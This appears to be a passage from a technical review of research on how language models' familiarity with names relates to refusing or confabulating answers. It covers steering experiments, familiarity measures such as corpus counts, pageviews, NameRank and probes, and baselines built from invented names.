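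Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma 2 where Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model, was born, and strengthened the unknown-entity feature in steps of 100. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At 100 it answered Germany, and from 200 to 400 it declined. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and from 700 upward the replies were partly garbled, some of them about a "Leo Barnhart". Testing only one strength could therefore mislead, since the model declined at 300 but produced nonsense at 900.

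Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, ran a fuller version on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the only one of the four largest models tested that ever declined to answer. The names were those of the famous, obscure and invented athletes from the earlier Polish study. The familiarity direction here was the average layer-30 activation for famous athletes minus the average for the other two groups. Brzezinka added it to the model's activations in 13 amounts.

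Without steering, the model declined to describe 24% of the famous athletes and 73% of the obscure and invented ones. As Brzezinka pushed the activations away from familiarity, the rate for famous athletes rose steadily to 100%. Pushing toward familiarity lowered the rate for the other athletes to zero, and the share of replies about them that were coherent biographies rose from 27% to 100%. Some of the biographies of obscure athletes may have been true, since the count didn't depend on accuracy, but those of invented athletes were all confabulated.

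Random directions of the same size never made the model decline in Polish. At the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they made every reply empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. So the result isn't just an effect of adding a large vector to the model's activations. But the control is crude, because it only rules out arbitrary directions. Famous athletes differ from the rest in popularity and in the form of their names as well as in what the model knows about them, and a direction that encoded any of these differences could have had the same effect.

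Brzezinka's pushes on Gemma 4 were smaller than those in the Gemma 2 experiments, where Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the activation. By Brzezinka's formula, the strongest push that made Gemma 4 decline to answer questions about every famous athlete was about 39% of the activation's length, and the push that stopped it from declining to answer about the others was 13%. Brzezinka applied the push at every position in the text, including the words of the answer as the model wrote them, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

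The unsteered results fit the theory less well. As in the earlier study, the model declined to answer more often for obscure real athletes (81%) than for invented ones (64%). The theory predicts the reverse, though chance could again explain the difference. Among the famous athletes, the model tended to decline for those with the weakest familiarity signals (an AUROC of 0.955). Among the obscure and invented names, the signal hardly predicted which ones it would decline.

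Brzezinka also found a second direction, at layer 44, by comparing unfamiliar names that the model declined with those it answered. Pushing the model's activations against this direction cut the rate of declining from 73% to 36% for unfamiliar names but had no effect on famous ones. The direction was nearly at right angles to the familiarity direction. Gemma 4 thus seems to represent familiarity in its middle layers and to represent whether to decline separately, in later layers.

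### The same features at ordinary strengths

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed a feature and observed the reply. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, asked whether the model relies on the feature when nobody interferes with it. They found that the two features Ferrando and colleagues had published for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 still separated known from unknown entities, with AUROCs of 0.874 for the known-entity feature and 0.745 for the unknown-entity one. Steering with the published method also still worked, raising the rate of declining from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

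Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to about the 95th percentile of its values on ordinary text, instead of a value far outside its usual range. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, the model declined only 1.5 percentage points more often, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. When they set the feature to the value that the published steering reaches, the increase was 12 points. They edited only the last piece of the name, whereas the published method steers from the name to the end of the question, which probably explains why the increase was 12 points and not the earlier 46.

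In another test, they paired questions about known and unknown entities of the same kind. The model declined 27.7 points more often when the entity was unknown. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question into its known partner reproduced 12% of that gap, or about three points, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The published features can be used to control whether the model declines, but at ordinary strengths they account for little of that behavior.

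Familiarity still has some effect. Like Brzezinka, Che and Li built directions from the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the direction's value from an unknown question into a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in how often the model declined, while copying it the other way removed only 7%. An ordinary amount of unfamiliarity at the last piece of a name is therefore nearly enough to make Llama decline, but other parts of the model seem to carry the same information, so removing it in one place changes little. Gemma 2 showed the reverse pattern, with 27% reproduced and 61% removed.

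These tests probably understate the features' role, because each edit changes only one position in one layer. In a control experiment with a direction that controls whether the model refuses instructions, removing it at one position lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues removed their unknown-entity direction from all of the model's weights and found that the model declined to answer much less often, an effect that an edit at one position could easily miss.

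Che and Li asked a model the same questions about 500 entities under a common name and a rare alias, for example "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" The common name made the model 11.2 points more accurate and also strengthened its known-entity feature. Copying the model's whole activation from the common name to the alias gave nearly all of the improvement, 10.6 points, but copying only the known-entity feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. Strengthening the feature therefore did not help the model recall the facts. Haiku's mistake about Karpathy suggests that the feature can also be active when a model lacks the relevant facts, without any intervention. An active known-entity feature is thus evidence that the model treats the name as known, but whether it knows a particular fact has to be checked separately.

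### Models that answer by default

In some models, recognition has no useful effect on whether the model declines to answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Che and Li found a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated real entities from made-up ones, but in the later layers it made the words that open a refusal less likely. When they asked for the capital of the made-up country "Norlandia", the model's internal prediction at layer 25 was to copy the first piece of the name, with a probability of about 99%, and removing the direction changed almost nothing. They also cite a replication by Vicentino on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, in which steering single features did not improve calibration and removing several at once increased hallucination.

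Factors other than a name's familiarity can also make a model decline to answer. In Brzezinka's larger set of Polish names, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 declined 52 to 64% of the time on real athletes, writers and musicians but 3% on cities. Brzezinka interprets this as caution about biographies, in addition to any knowledge signal. In a test that mixes people and places, that caution could look like a difference in how well the model recognizes names.

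In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked for features responsible for false answers, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B. Of 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, the model answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Kazei found features associated with declining but none specific to confabulation, and concluded that the model gives false answers when its usual process for answering runs without the needed fact. In Haiku, by contrast, declining was the default and recognition had to suppress it.

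Pushing Qwen's activations in any of three directions made most of its wrong answers open like refusals, but only about a third of those replies were real refusals. The rest went on to give an answer. Counting only opening phrases would therefore have overstated the effect about threefold. Forcing Qwen to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, worked just as well. In the smaller Gemma 2, however, a push larger than the activation itself produced complete refusals 87% of the time. Pushing Qwen the opposite way turned most of its refusals into false answers but left its correct answers intact, so these directions seem to affect how a reply begins and not what the model knows.

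Qwen refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events named a year, which may have been enough to trigger the refusals. Qwen refused none of the 153 questions about obscure facts from before that date, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, and answered about two thirds of them wrongly. The model therefore had no tendency to refuse such questions that a familiar name could have switched off.

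## Measuring how familiar a model is with an entity

The experiments on features compared names that researchers had already sorted into groups, such as famous, obscure and invented. To find out whether errors peak between the extremes, a tester has to place every name on a scale of familiarity. A useful scale should put the physicist with forty author lists above an invented name and below a well-documented person. Some measures count how much text mentions an entity and others are based on what a model does with the name, and they often give different results for the same person.

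### Counting mentions in the training text

The most direct measure of exposure is how often a name occurs in the model's training text, but only a few developers publish that text. *PhantomBench* used Infini-gram, a tool that finds exact phrases in very large collections, to search Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens on which the open model OLMo-7B was trained. Because Infini-gram is case-sensitive, the researchers added up the matches for each name as written, in capitals, in title case and in lower case. They only needed to know whether a made-up name occurred at all. A tester who needs a count should drop duplicate versions, because "Michael Jordan" as written is already in title case and would be counted twice.

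Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, ran the same kind of search on the Pile, the only text the open Pythia models were trained on. For each of eight kinds of fact, they looked up 1,000 names, half of them real and half invented. Depending on the kind of fact, the median count was between 112 and 1,989 for real names and between 0 and 2 for invented ones. One or two matches are therefore weak evidence that the training text mentions a particular entity.

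Exact counts can be too high or too low. A search for the physicist's full name might find 60 matches, 20 of them about a swimmer with the same name, and miss author lists that print only the physicist's initials. Reading a sample of the matches catches the overcount and shows whether the text states facts about the physicist or only lists her name, but it takes far longer than the search.

For a closed model, an entity's count in a public text collection is a reasonable substitute for its count in the training data, because Kandpal and colleagues found that counts agreed closely across the collections they compared.

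### Pageviews and language editions

Wikipedia pageviews and sitelinks (the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity) are both free. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compared them with the share of models that correctly answered factual questions about places and institutions. The correlation with sitelinks was 0.50 across 557 questions. For the 78 questions with pageview data, the correlation with pageviews was 0.77, and sitelinks added nothing once pageviews were accounted for.

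Those figures come from entities that have Wikipedia articles. Li and Shi tested 4,685 entities, and 66% of them had no article. Among the rest, pageviews correlated strongly with recognition for actors (0.83) and athletes (0.86), but hardly at all for computer science professors (0.11) or less prominent researchers (0.05). The last figure is based on few people, because only 8% of those researchers had an article.

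Pageviews also measure current interest, while a model learns from text written earlier. For 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, Li and Shi found that recognition rose from 0.61 in the least-viewed tenth to 0.95 in the most-viewed. Peak views mattered much more than how long interest lasted, probably because people write most of the text about an event when interest peaks. Last month's pageviews could therefore rank an entity far too low if interest in it peaked earlier.

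A popular page doesn't guarantee that the model has learned a particular fact. Li found that when an entity had articles in five languages or fewer, models correctly answered 30% of questions about names and 26% of questions about years. With 16 or more languages, they correctly answered 73% and 47%. The top group had only 39 questions, but its gap between names and years makes sense, since thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge and few of them give the year it opened.

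### Citation counts

Most researchers have no Wikipedia article, so citations are the obvious substitute for Wikipedia-based measures. Li gave 140 models the names of 345 computer scientists and asked for each person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Recognition had a Spearman correlation of 0.575 with citations and 0.561 with the h-index. Spearman correlation compares only how two measures rank people, and the h-index is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Together, citations and the h-index explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition.

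On average, 7% of the models recognized a given researcher with fewer than 100 citations, and 59% recognized one with 10,000 or more. Researchers with few citations were almost always obscure to the models, but some with many citations were too. In some of those cases, the citation database had wrongly credited the researcher with a namesake's papers.

Li and Shi found a weaker relationship among 603 researchers. Citations and the h-index each explained about 22% of the variation, and together they explained 28%. The two estimates aren't independent, since Li is the first author of both papers. The relationship may be weaker because Li and Shi included only researchers with 500 to 30,000 citations, while Li's sample ran from almost none to more than 50,000. Correlations tend to shrink when the people in a sample are fairly similar. A tester comparing moderately known researchers should probably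 expect a result closer to Li and Shi's.

Citations would be especially misleading for the physicist. If each of her forty papers had 100 citations, her total would be 4,000, which looks like the record of a prominent scientist. Dividing each paper's citations among fifty authors would leave her with 80. Li and Shi tried this kind of division, and it raised the explained variation only slightly, to 26%. Even with similar citation counts, the models recognized professors at MIT and Berkeley more often than professors at the San Diego and Irvine campuses of the University of California. Li and Shi attribute the difference to how much English-language writing, such as newsletters and tutorials, mentions the professors.

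### Asking for one specific fact

Li and Shi's NameRank score is based on testing models directly. An entity's score is the share of models that can state a specific true fact about it. Li and Shi tested 36 models from Western and Chinese developers, ranging from small open models to the strongest commercial ones. The entities fell into 54 groups, including mathematics olympiad medallists, actors, software projects and research papers.

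For each entity, Li and Shi compiled a reference answer from sources such as bibliographic databases and award records. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, compared every reply with it. The judge could also use its own knowledge, but only to reject false claims or to credit facts it could verify. Details a model could guess from the description in the question, such as a nationality or a likely employer, received no credit. The full design required 168,660 replies. Testing a single model takes far fewer but still requires a reference answer for every entity.

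Invented names scored close to zero, averaging 0.01 for 41 people and artifacts. Four invented papers averaged 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess the topic or venue. These low scores show that the judge rarely credits lucky guesses.

Contributors to the DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 reports, the closest match in the data to the physicist, scored above that floor but far below ordinary researchers. Li and Shi checked whether this was because the models' training data predated the lists. Models whose training data ended after OpenAI published its list scored 0.04 on those names, compared with 0.05 for earlier models. On the DeepSeek list, the score rose from 0.01 for earlier models to 0.12 for later ones. Li and Shi discount this rise because newer models improved by more on other groups, but they compare absolute differences, and a twelvefold increase could well be an effect of publication.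 The scores may also be somewhat too low for obscure people if some true facts are missing from both the reference answers and the judge's knowledge.

In seven of ten pairs, the tool or company scored higher on recognition than the person who made it. Jiayi Weng, an engineer at OpenAI, scored 0.22, while his open-source library Tianshou scored 0.78. A quarter of the replies about Weng mentioned Tianshou, but none of the replies about Tianshou mentioned him. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, was an exception, scoring 0.78 against 0.17 for her new company. Naming the tool in the question about its maker changed recognition by −0.01 on average, once the judge ignored replies that only repeated the added information. A tester therefore has to measure familiarity with the entity in the question, since a model can be very familiar with a library and have little information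 about its author.

The entity accounted for 56% of the variation in the verdicts and the model for 9%. The absolute scores depend on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 judged a sample of the same replies and ranked the groups in the same order as Gemini had, but GPT-5.1 was much stricter, crediting 18% of the replies about ordinary researchers where Gemini credited 42%. When Li and Shi rephrased the question, the averages barely changed, but the verdict for a given model and entity changed in 9 to 10% of cases. These changes cancel out across 36 models, but they matter to someone testing which names a single model knows.

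Li and Shi's data also give a rough indication of how often models answer without knowing. Of 128,349 replies that were not refusals, 43,831, or about a third, earned no credit. These include vague statements and repetitions of the question as well as false biographies, so a third is an upper limit on the share that were confabulated, not counting credited replies that mixed errors with a true fact. Similarity to the reference answer couldn't separate the two groups. It averaged 0.88 for credited replies and 0.80 for the others, with heavy overlap, because a made-up biography of a computer scientist still resembles a real one.

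Models also decline some questions they could answer. In Li's benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions at the fifth of seven levels of obscurity, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85%. Li thinks much of the difference likely comes from the newer model's caution. A recognition test that offers "unknown" as a reply can therefore underestimate what a cautious model knows.

### Reading familiarity before the answer

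A tester who has the model's weights can use a probe to estimate familiarity before the model writes anything. Brzezinka's familiarity signal, for example, separated famous athletes from invented ones. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tried to predict the share of questions about an entity that the model would get right, which is more useful than familiarity.

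The researchers gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by the name. They took the activations at the name's last token from three consecutive layers about three quarters of the way through the model, then rescaled and averaged them. The probe multiplies each resulting number by a learned weight, adds the products to get a total x, and converts x to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x). A total of 0.2 gives a score of 0.55, which predicts that the model will answer 55% of the questions correctly.

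Gottesman and Geva trained and tested the probe on 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions each. For entities held out of training, its predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The models ranged from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 2 and its derivative Vicuna (2023). In a separate test on biographies, its predictions correlated with the share of correct claims at 0.66 to 0.77.

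Pageviews did much worse, with a correlation with accuracy of 0.25 to 0.32. That comparison puts pageviews at a disadvantage because they vary by factors of thousands, so a few very popular pages can dominate the calculation. Using the logarithm of pageviews (with a threshold) raised one model's correlation for biographies from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to the probe's 0.66, though the probe stayed ahead for the other models and tasks.

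Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time. Over 20 entities, accuracy rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's score by 0.18. The extra training also made the model worse at questions about other entities, but the probe's scores for those barely changed. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the score went from 0.46 to 0.49. The researchers then copied the activations for an entity's name past most of the later layers and recovered almost all the lost accuracy, so the facts were still stored. The probe therefore seems to measure stored knowledge, including facts the model fails to recall.

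The probe tended to give too high a score to the entities the model knew least about, which is a serious drawback for finding half-known names. It also can't identify which facts the model is missing. For example, a score of 0.55 for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

Srinivas and colleagues trained a newer probe to distinguish real names from invented ones in the Pythia models. It reached an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than two billion parameters. It did worst on people's places of birth and death. More of the invented names in those categories occurred in the Pile, the models' training data, which may explain the lower scores. The real names typically had hundreds of mentions or more, so the result doesn't show how the probe would score a name with forty mentions. The scores are for each model's best layer, so they are probably somewhat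 inflated.

Both teams used the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. A name would be a good candidate for partial familiarity if one probe classed it as real and the other gave it a low knowledge score, but neither team tried both probes on the same names.

### Asking the model how well it knows a name

The easiest method is to ask the model. When Wang and Song asked directly, models answered that they recognized some made-up names. Li and Shi instead asked for comparisons, giving 3,350 pairs drawn from 400 real and 30 invented entities to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model which entity in a pair it knew more specific, verifiable facts about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognized neither.

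Li and Shi used the Bradley–Terry method to calculate a ranking from each model's choices. The method assigns every entity a strength, so that an entity with strength 3 should win three out of four comparisons with an entity of strength 1. Each model's ranking correlated at 0.53 to 0.61 with NameRank scores, which reflect how many of the 36 models know the entity. Averaging the three rankings raised the correlation to 0.83. But among entities that a model had already shown it knew, the correlation between its ranking and its own earlier answers was 0.04, −0.06 and −0.09 for the three models. The three models' rankings agreed with each other at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that the models' choices mostly follow a shared sense of how famous a name is.

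The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the comparison uses a graded score for a single reply per entity, and that score depends partly on how detailed the reference answer is. Li and Shi warn against using the score to compare how deeply a model knows different entities. Other results in the same experiment suggest that self-reports contain some information about the model's own knowledge. In the few cases where a model knew only the less famous of two names (14 to 69 per model), it chose the more famous one at most 9% of the time and often declined to choose. The models also preferred an invented entity to a known one only once in 684 comparisons.

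Self-reports can help screen out invented names, but they are a poor way to rank names of intermediate familiarity. They also make the test circular. It is meant to show whether a model treats a name as known when it lacks the facts, and claiming to know such a name is an example of that behaviour. If testers used these claims to measure familiarity, the models that overclaim most would appear to be familiar with the most names.

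### One exposure measure and one recognition test

The practical choice is to count an entity's mentions in text and, separately, to test whether the model can state a specific fact about it. Neither is enough alone, but together they distinguish the physicist from someone with forty detailed obituaries, who has the same mention count, and from an invented name, which gets much the same test result.

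| Mentions of the entity | Model states a specific fact | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many or some | Yes | The model knows something about the entity |
| Many or some | No | Partial familiarity, or a stored fact the model can't retrieve |
| None | No | Total ignorance |
| None | Yes | A lucky guess, or a spelling or source that the count missed |

Counts of a name in a training corpus or a similar public collection measure exposure better than Wikipedia pageviews, because people like the physicist usually have no article. Pageviews are good enough for a study restricted to entities with articles, and they make it easy to divide those entities into popularity deciles, but such a study will miss many half-known names.

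Recognition should be tested on the model under study, using NameRank's rule that an answer counts only if it gives a specific fact not already in the question. Asking in several wordings reduces the chance that one unlucky reply puts a name in the wrong group. A second round that asks for a best guess can uncover facts that a cautious model leaves out. The questions used to sort names should differ from those used later to measure errors. Otherwise, a group chosen because the model got certain questions wrong will have a 100% error rate on them.

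Reading the matches behind each count helps with the second row of the table. If none of the physicist's forty matches mentions where she studied, a wrong answer about her doctorate is unlikely to be a retrieval failure. If several do, it could be one, and the name should not yet count as half-known.

Exposure is only a proxy for whether the model recognizes a name. Claude 3.5 Haiku treated Josh Batson's name as unfamiliar even though he had published papers. With open weights, a tester can add a probe trained on real and invented names to check which low-scoring names the model treats as familiar. With a closed model, the second row will include some names the model retained nothing about, and these may make half-known names look more like invented ones than they are.

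## Setting a baseline with invented names

To find out how much partial familiarity contributes to false answers, a tester needs to ask the same kinds of questions about invented people, whom the model can't know. The rate of false answers to those questions is the baseline. Suppose a model gives false answers to 45% of questions about people like the physicist. If the baseline is 40%, the model's familiarity with her name probably adds little. If the baseline is 5%, familiarity is the most likely cause of the difference.

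Invented names make a good baseline because the model has no stored facts about them, so a wrong answer can't be a retrieval failure. The tester also needs no reference answers, because any specific claim about a nonexistent person is false.

### Making names that nobody has

The usual method is to recombine parts of real names. For technical terms, *PhantomBench* replaced half the words in a real term with words from other terms or with blends of two words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". For entities, it combined common patterns such as "Methods in" or "Battle for" with more specific phrases from the same category, producing "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner". After filtering out every result that occurred in Dolma, it had about 37,000 terms and 25,500 entities. The entities include conferences, elections, festivals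 and accidents but, for privacy reasons, no people.

Invented names should also look as real as the names they will be compared with. Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the benchmark's names from 1 to 5 for specificity and plausibility. Invented names averaged 2.6 for specificity, and rare real names averaged 3.6. For plausibility, the averages were 3.7 and 4.3, but the sample was too small for that difference to be statistically significant. A vague name could raise or lower the baseline, because a model may be more likely to question it or more likely to explain it from its words.

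To invent people's names, a tester could swap first names and surnames within the group under study, such as obscure physicists, so that the invented names match the real ones in length, language and style. But ordinary combinations usually belong to somebody. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made SyntHal, a set of 3,000 test questions about invented people, companies, stars and other subjects. They checked every name against Wikipedia and Wikidata and flagged only five, all superheroes such as "Captain Lake". Yet one of their invented people is called Emily Brown, a name that many real women have. The check catches famous namesakes, but it could miss one with forty mentions, and the model would then half know the name. For researchers' names, a tester would need to search at least the web and bibliographic databases.

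Chatbots are a poor source of invented names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked models for biographies of fictional experts and found that they reused a small pool of names. Claude Sonnet 4 used "Elena Vasquez" in about two thirds of its replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used "Aris Thorne" in 93%. People have since published so much generated text that these names are all over the web. On Zenodo, a public research repository, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records from nonexistent journals, and Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. A newer model may well have seen her name in training.

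An invented name also stops being unseen once somebody publishes it. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* reports that scientists made up an eye condition called bixonimania in 2024 and posted findings about it online. Chatbots then began presenting it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Models could also encounter the names in a published benchmark, so a method for generating new names is more useful than a fixed list.

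Some researchers remove invented names that the model takes for real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) kept a made-up entity only if the model gave it less than a 0.5 probability of being real. This made sense because the study needed entities about which the model's beliefs were clear. In a baseline, the same filter would discard the names most likely to produce false answers, so the measured rate of false answers would be too low.

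### Familiarity borrowed from words

A model can know the parts of a name without knowing the name itself. *PhantomBench* includes an event called "Delta Air train crash". When asked where it happened, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and attributed it to Delta Air Lines, a real airline. An invented business in a real town raises the same problem.

An invented name's appearance can strongly affect how often models confabulate about it. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open models to write code with software packages that don't exist. The models did so 14% of the time when the package name was a misspelling of a real one, and 94% of the time when it was correctly spelled but fictional, such as "dotenv-vault-lite" for JavaScript. Misspelled names are probably easier to catch because the model can suggest the similarly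 named real package as a correction. "dotenv-vault-lite" has no such close match, and it is built from words that belong in package names. The kind of name also matters, since the rate for invented Java libraries was only 33%.

Further training in a field doesn't reliably reduce false answers. A version of Mistral 7B trained further on legal text gave them for 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the original. But MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, gave them for 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. To estimate how much familiar parts of a name add to the rate of false answers, a test can compare two sets of invented names, one built from common parts and one from unusual parts, as in SyntHal's "Busu Bobaka", provided the names in both sets look equally plausible.

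### How often models answer anyway

*PhantomBench* asked models four kinds of question: whether the thing exists, what it means, when it originated and where. The researchers counted every reply, including a "yes" to the first question, as false unless the model declined to answer. Six core models answered questions about the full set. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest overall rate of false answers, 7.3%, and Gemma 3 12B, a model of similar size, had the highest, 73.3%.

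Averaged over the six models, the false-answer rate was 16.2% for existence, 22% for dates, 29% for places and 33.4% for meaning. The researchers then tested more models, 21 in all, on smaller subsets. These are some of the results for 1,200 invented entities, as percentages of false answers:

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
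| Llama 3 70B | 8 | 24 | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15 | 67 | 48 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

Larger models did not reliably give fewer false answers. In the Qwen 3 family, false answers mostly fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters and then rose sharply at 32 billion, and the larger Llama model did much worse than the smaller one. The small Llama may have done well partly because it was cautious in general, since the models that declined invented concepts most often also tended to decline more questions about common real ones. A baseline therefore needs some well-known names alongside the invented ones, because otherwise a model that refuses every question would get a perfect score.

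The two reasoning models, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, were good at spotting a nonexistent entity when asked directly and bad at every other question. They differ from the other models in more than reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The researchers also compared the low and medium reasoning settings of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and found fewer false answers at medium. But at medium the model often ran out of space before it answered. It finished only 52% of its replies about where an entity was located, and 68% of those were false. If all the unfinished replies had ended in refusals, the false-answer rate would have been 35%, and if they had all ended in false answers, 83%. The rate at the low setting was 80%, which is within that range, so the extra reasoning may not have helped.

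### Questions that take existence for granted

The gap between "Does it exist?" and "Where is it?" matters because people rarely ask the first. A question like "When was the Octave of Florian established?" presupposes that the holiday exists. Linguists call words that carry such assumptions presupposition triggers, and *the* before a description is one of them. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) examines how the choice of trigger affects whether models accept a false assumption.

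*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) gives a test for presuppositions in questions. A question has a presupposition if it assumes some fact without evidence and removing the assumption would change what makes an answer true. "Who is the king of France now?" fails because it assumes there is a king. "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" passes because it assumes only that the book exists. For invented names, the test has to stop exempting assumptions of existence, because existence is what is in doubt.

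*PhantomBench* interprets its results as a sign that models fabricate more when a question presupposes that the term exists. This is probably part of the explanation, but the questions also differ in other ways. A model can construct a meaning from the words of an invented term, but it can't derive a date from them. For example, "levamisole dermatitis", one of the benchmark's terms, reads naturally as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, and the benchmark counts an unhedged reply saying so as false. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly confirmed that invented terms exist 14% of the time but gave a false date for only 1% of them, although only the date question presupposes existence.

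The tone of a request also has an effect. Dasu and colleagues used ten kinds of phrasing for their coding requests. The models wrote ungrounded code for 64% of requests phrased as routine work on internal documentation and about 43% of those phrased as a learner's question or a casual one. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, with 21 to 32 requests per phrasing, so the 21-point gap has a wide interval of 8 to 34 points. The questions about invented and real names should be identical. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves in use should prefer the wordings users choose, including their presuppositions.

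### Invented concepts and rare ones

*PhantomBench* also tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare real ones. It counted a real concept as rare if it had at most 15 exact matches in Dolma and as common if it had at least 500. It then measured how often models declined to answer in 64 settings, one for each combination of eight models, four kinds of question, and two kinds of concept (terms and entities). Across these settings, the rate for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts and 0.322 with the rate for common ones. Models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typo.

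A high correlation means that the two rates rise and fall together across settings, but one can still be much higher than the other. Suppose a model declines 30%, 50% and 70% of questions about invented names in three settings, and 10%, 30% and 50% of questions about rare real names. The correlation is 1, yet the model answers 20 percentage points more often when the name is real. The theory of partial familiarity predicts this gap, but a correlation doesn't measure it.

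The comparison has two further limits. It counts how often the model declines to answer, but an answer about a real concept may be correct. It also leaves out everything between 15 and 500 mentions, a range that would include the physicist's forty. So the result supports using invented names to estimate how a model treats things it has barely seen, but it provides little evidence on whether errors peak for names it has seen moderately often.

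*HalluHard* (2026) used the same question templates for invented artworks and paper titles and for niche real ones, namely works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to decline the invented items and struggle with the niche ones. The researchers suggest that niche items have left some traces in the training data and invented ones have not. If so, a baseline from invented names would understate how often the same model makes things up about obscure real ones. Familiarity with the name may not be the cause in every case, because a model may also have learned a fact about a niche paper and fail to retrieve it.

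### Why some questions are easier to fill in

Lu and colleagues looked for a property of the question that predicts confabulation. The SyntHal dataset covers 15 relations, such as a landmark and its country or a person and their father, with 200 invented subjects for each. The researchers used real examples to measure how linear each relation is inside a model.

Suppose a model's internal list of numbers had only two entries. The list for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 2) and for France (3, 2), while the Colosseum is (2, 5) and Italy (5, 5). One rule works for both pairs: double the first number and add one, and leave the second alone. If the same rule also takes other landmarks close to their countries, the relation is linear. In a real model the lists have thousands of entries, and the rule is

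predicted object = W × subject + b

where W is a table of multipliers and b a fixed list to add. The researchers fitted W and b on three quarters of the real pairs and tested them on the rest. The score is how much closer in direction the rule brings the subject's list to the object's, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way. Landmark and country scored 0.94, star and constellation 0.92, person and father 0.69, and company and chief executive 0.62.

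The rule works on any input, including a landmark that doesn't exist. One model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. Lu and colleagues hypothesize that a linear relation always supplies some plausible answer, which makes the missing knowledge harder to notice, while a less linear one gives the model no ready answer, so it is more likely to decline. Across the 15 relations, linearity correlated with the rate of false answers at 0.58 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.60 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.66 in Gemma 7B and 0.84 in Mistral 7B. The correlations stayed positive whichever single relation the researchers left out.

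The researchers present this as suggestive, not as proof of a mechanism. A simpler possible explanation is that a country is easier to guess than a father, however linear the relation, because there are fewer than 200 countries but countless possible fathers. They controlled for the number and spread of possible answers in six ways. Linearity still added significantly to the prediction with five of these controls, but not with the effective number of answers (p = 0.088), the measure that predicted the false answers best on its own. With only 15 relations, the two explanations are hard to separate.

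The baseline depends on what the tester asks, so both groups, invented people and half-known people, need the same mix of questions. The comparison is useless if the tester asks about the countries of invented people and the fathers of half-known ones.

### Instructions and hedges

The instruction in the prompt can affect the rate of false answers more than any property of the name. In SyntHal's main runs, the prompt required a single short phrase as the answer, and Qwen2.5 7B gave false answers 87% of the time. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 27%. With an instruction to answer only if it knew and otherwise to reply "I don't know", the rate was zero. Across the same three prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's rate went from 21% to about 0.1% to 0.03%. Only Mistral 7B had more than a negligible rate under the last prompt, at 4%.

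This apparent fix was tested only on invented subjects, so the runs don't show how many questions about real people the models would have declined under the same prompt. They do show that a baseline depends on both the model and the prompt.

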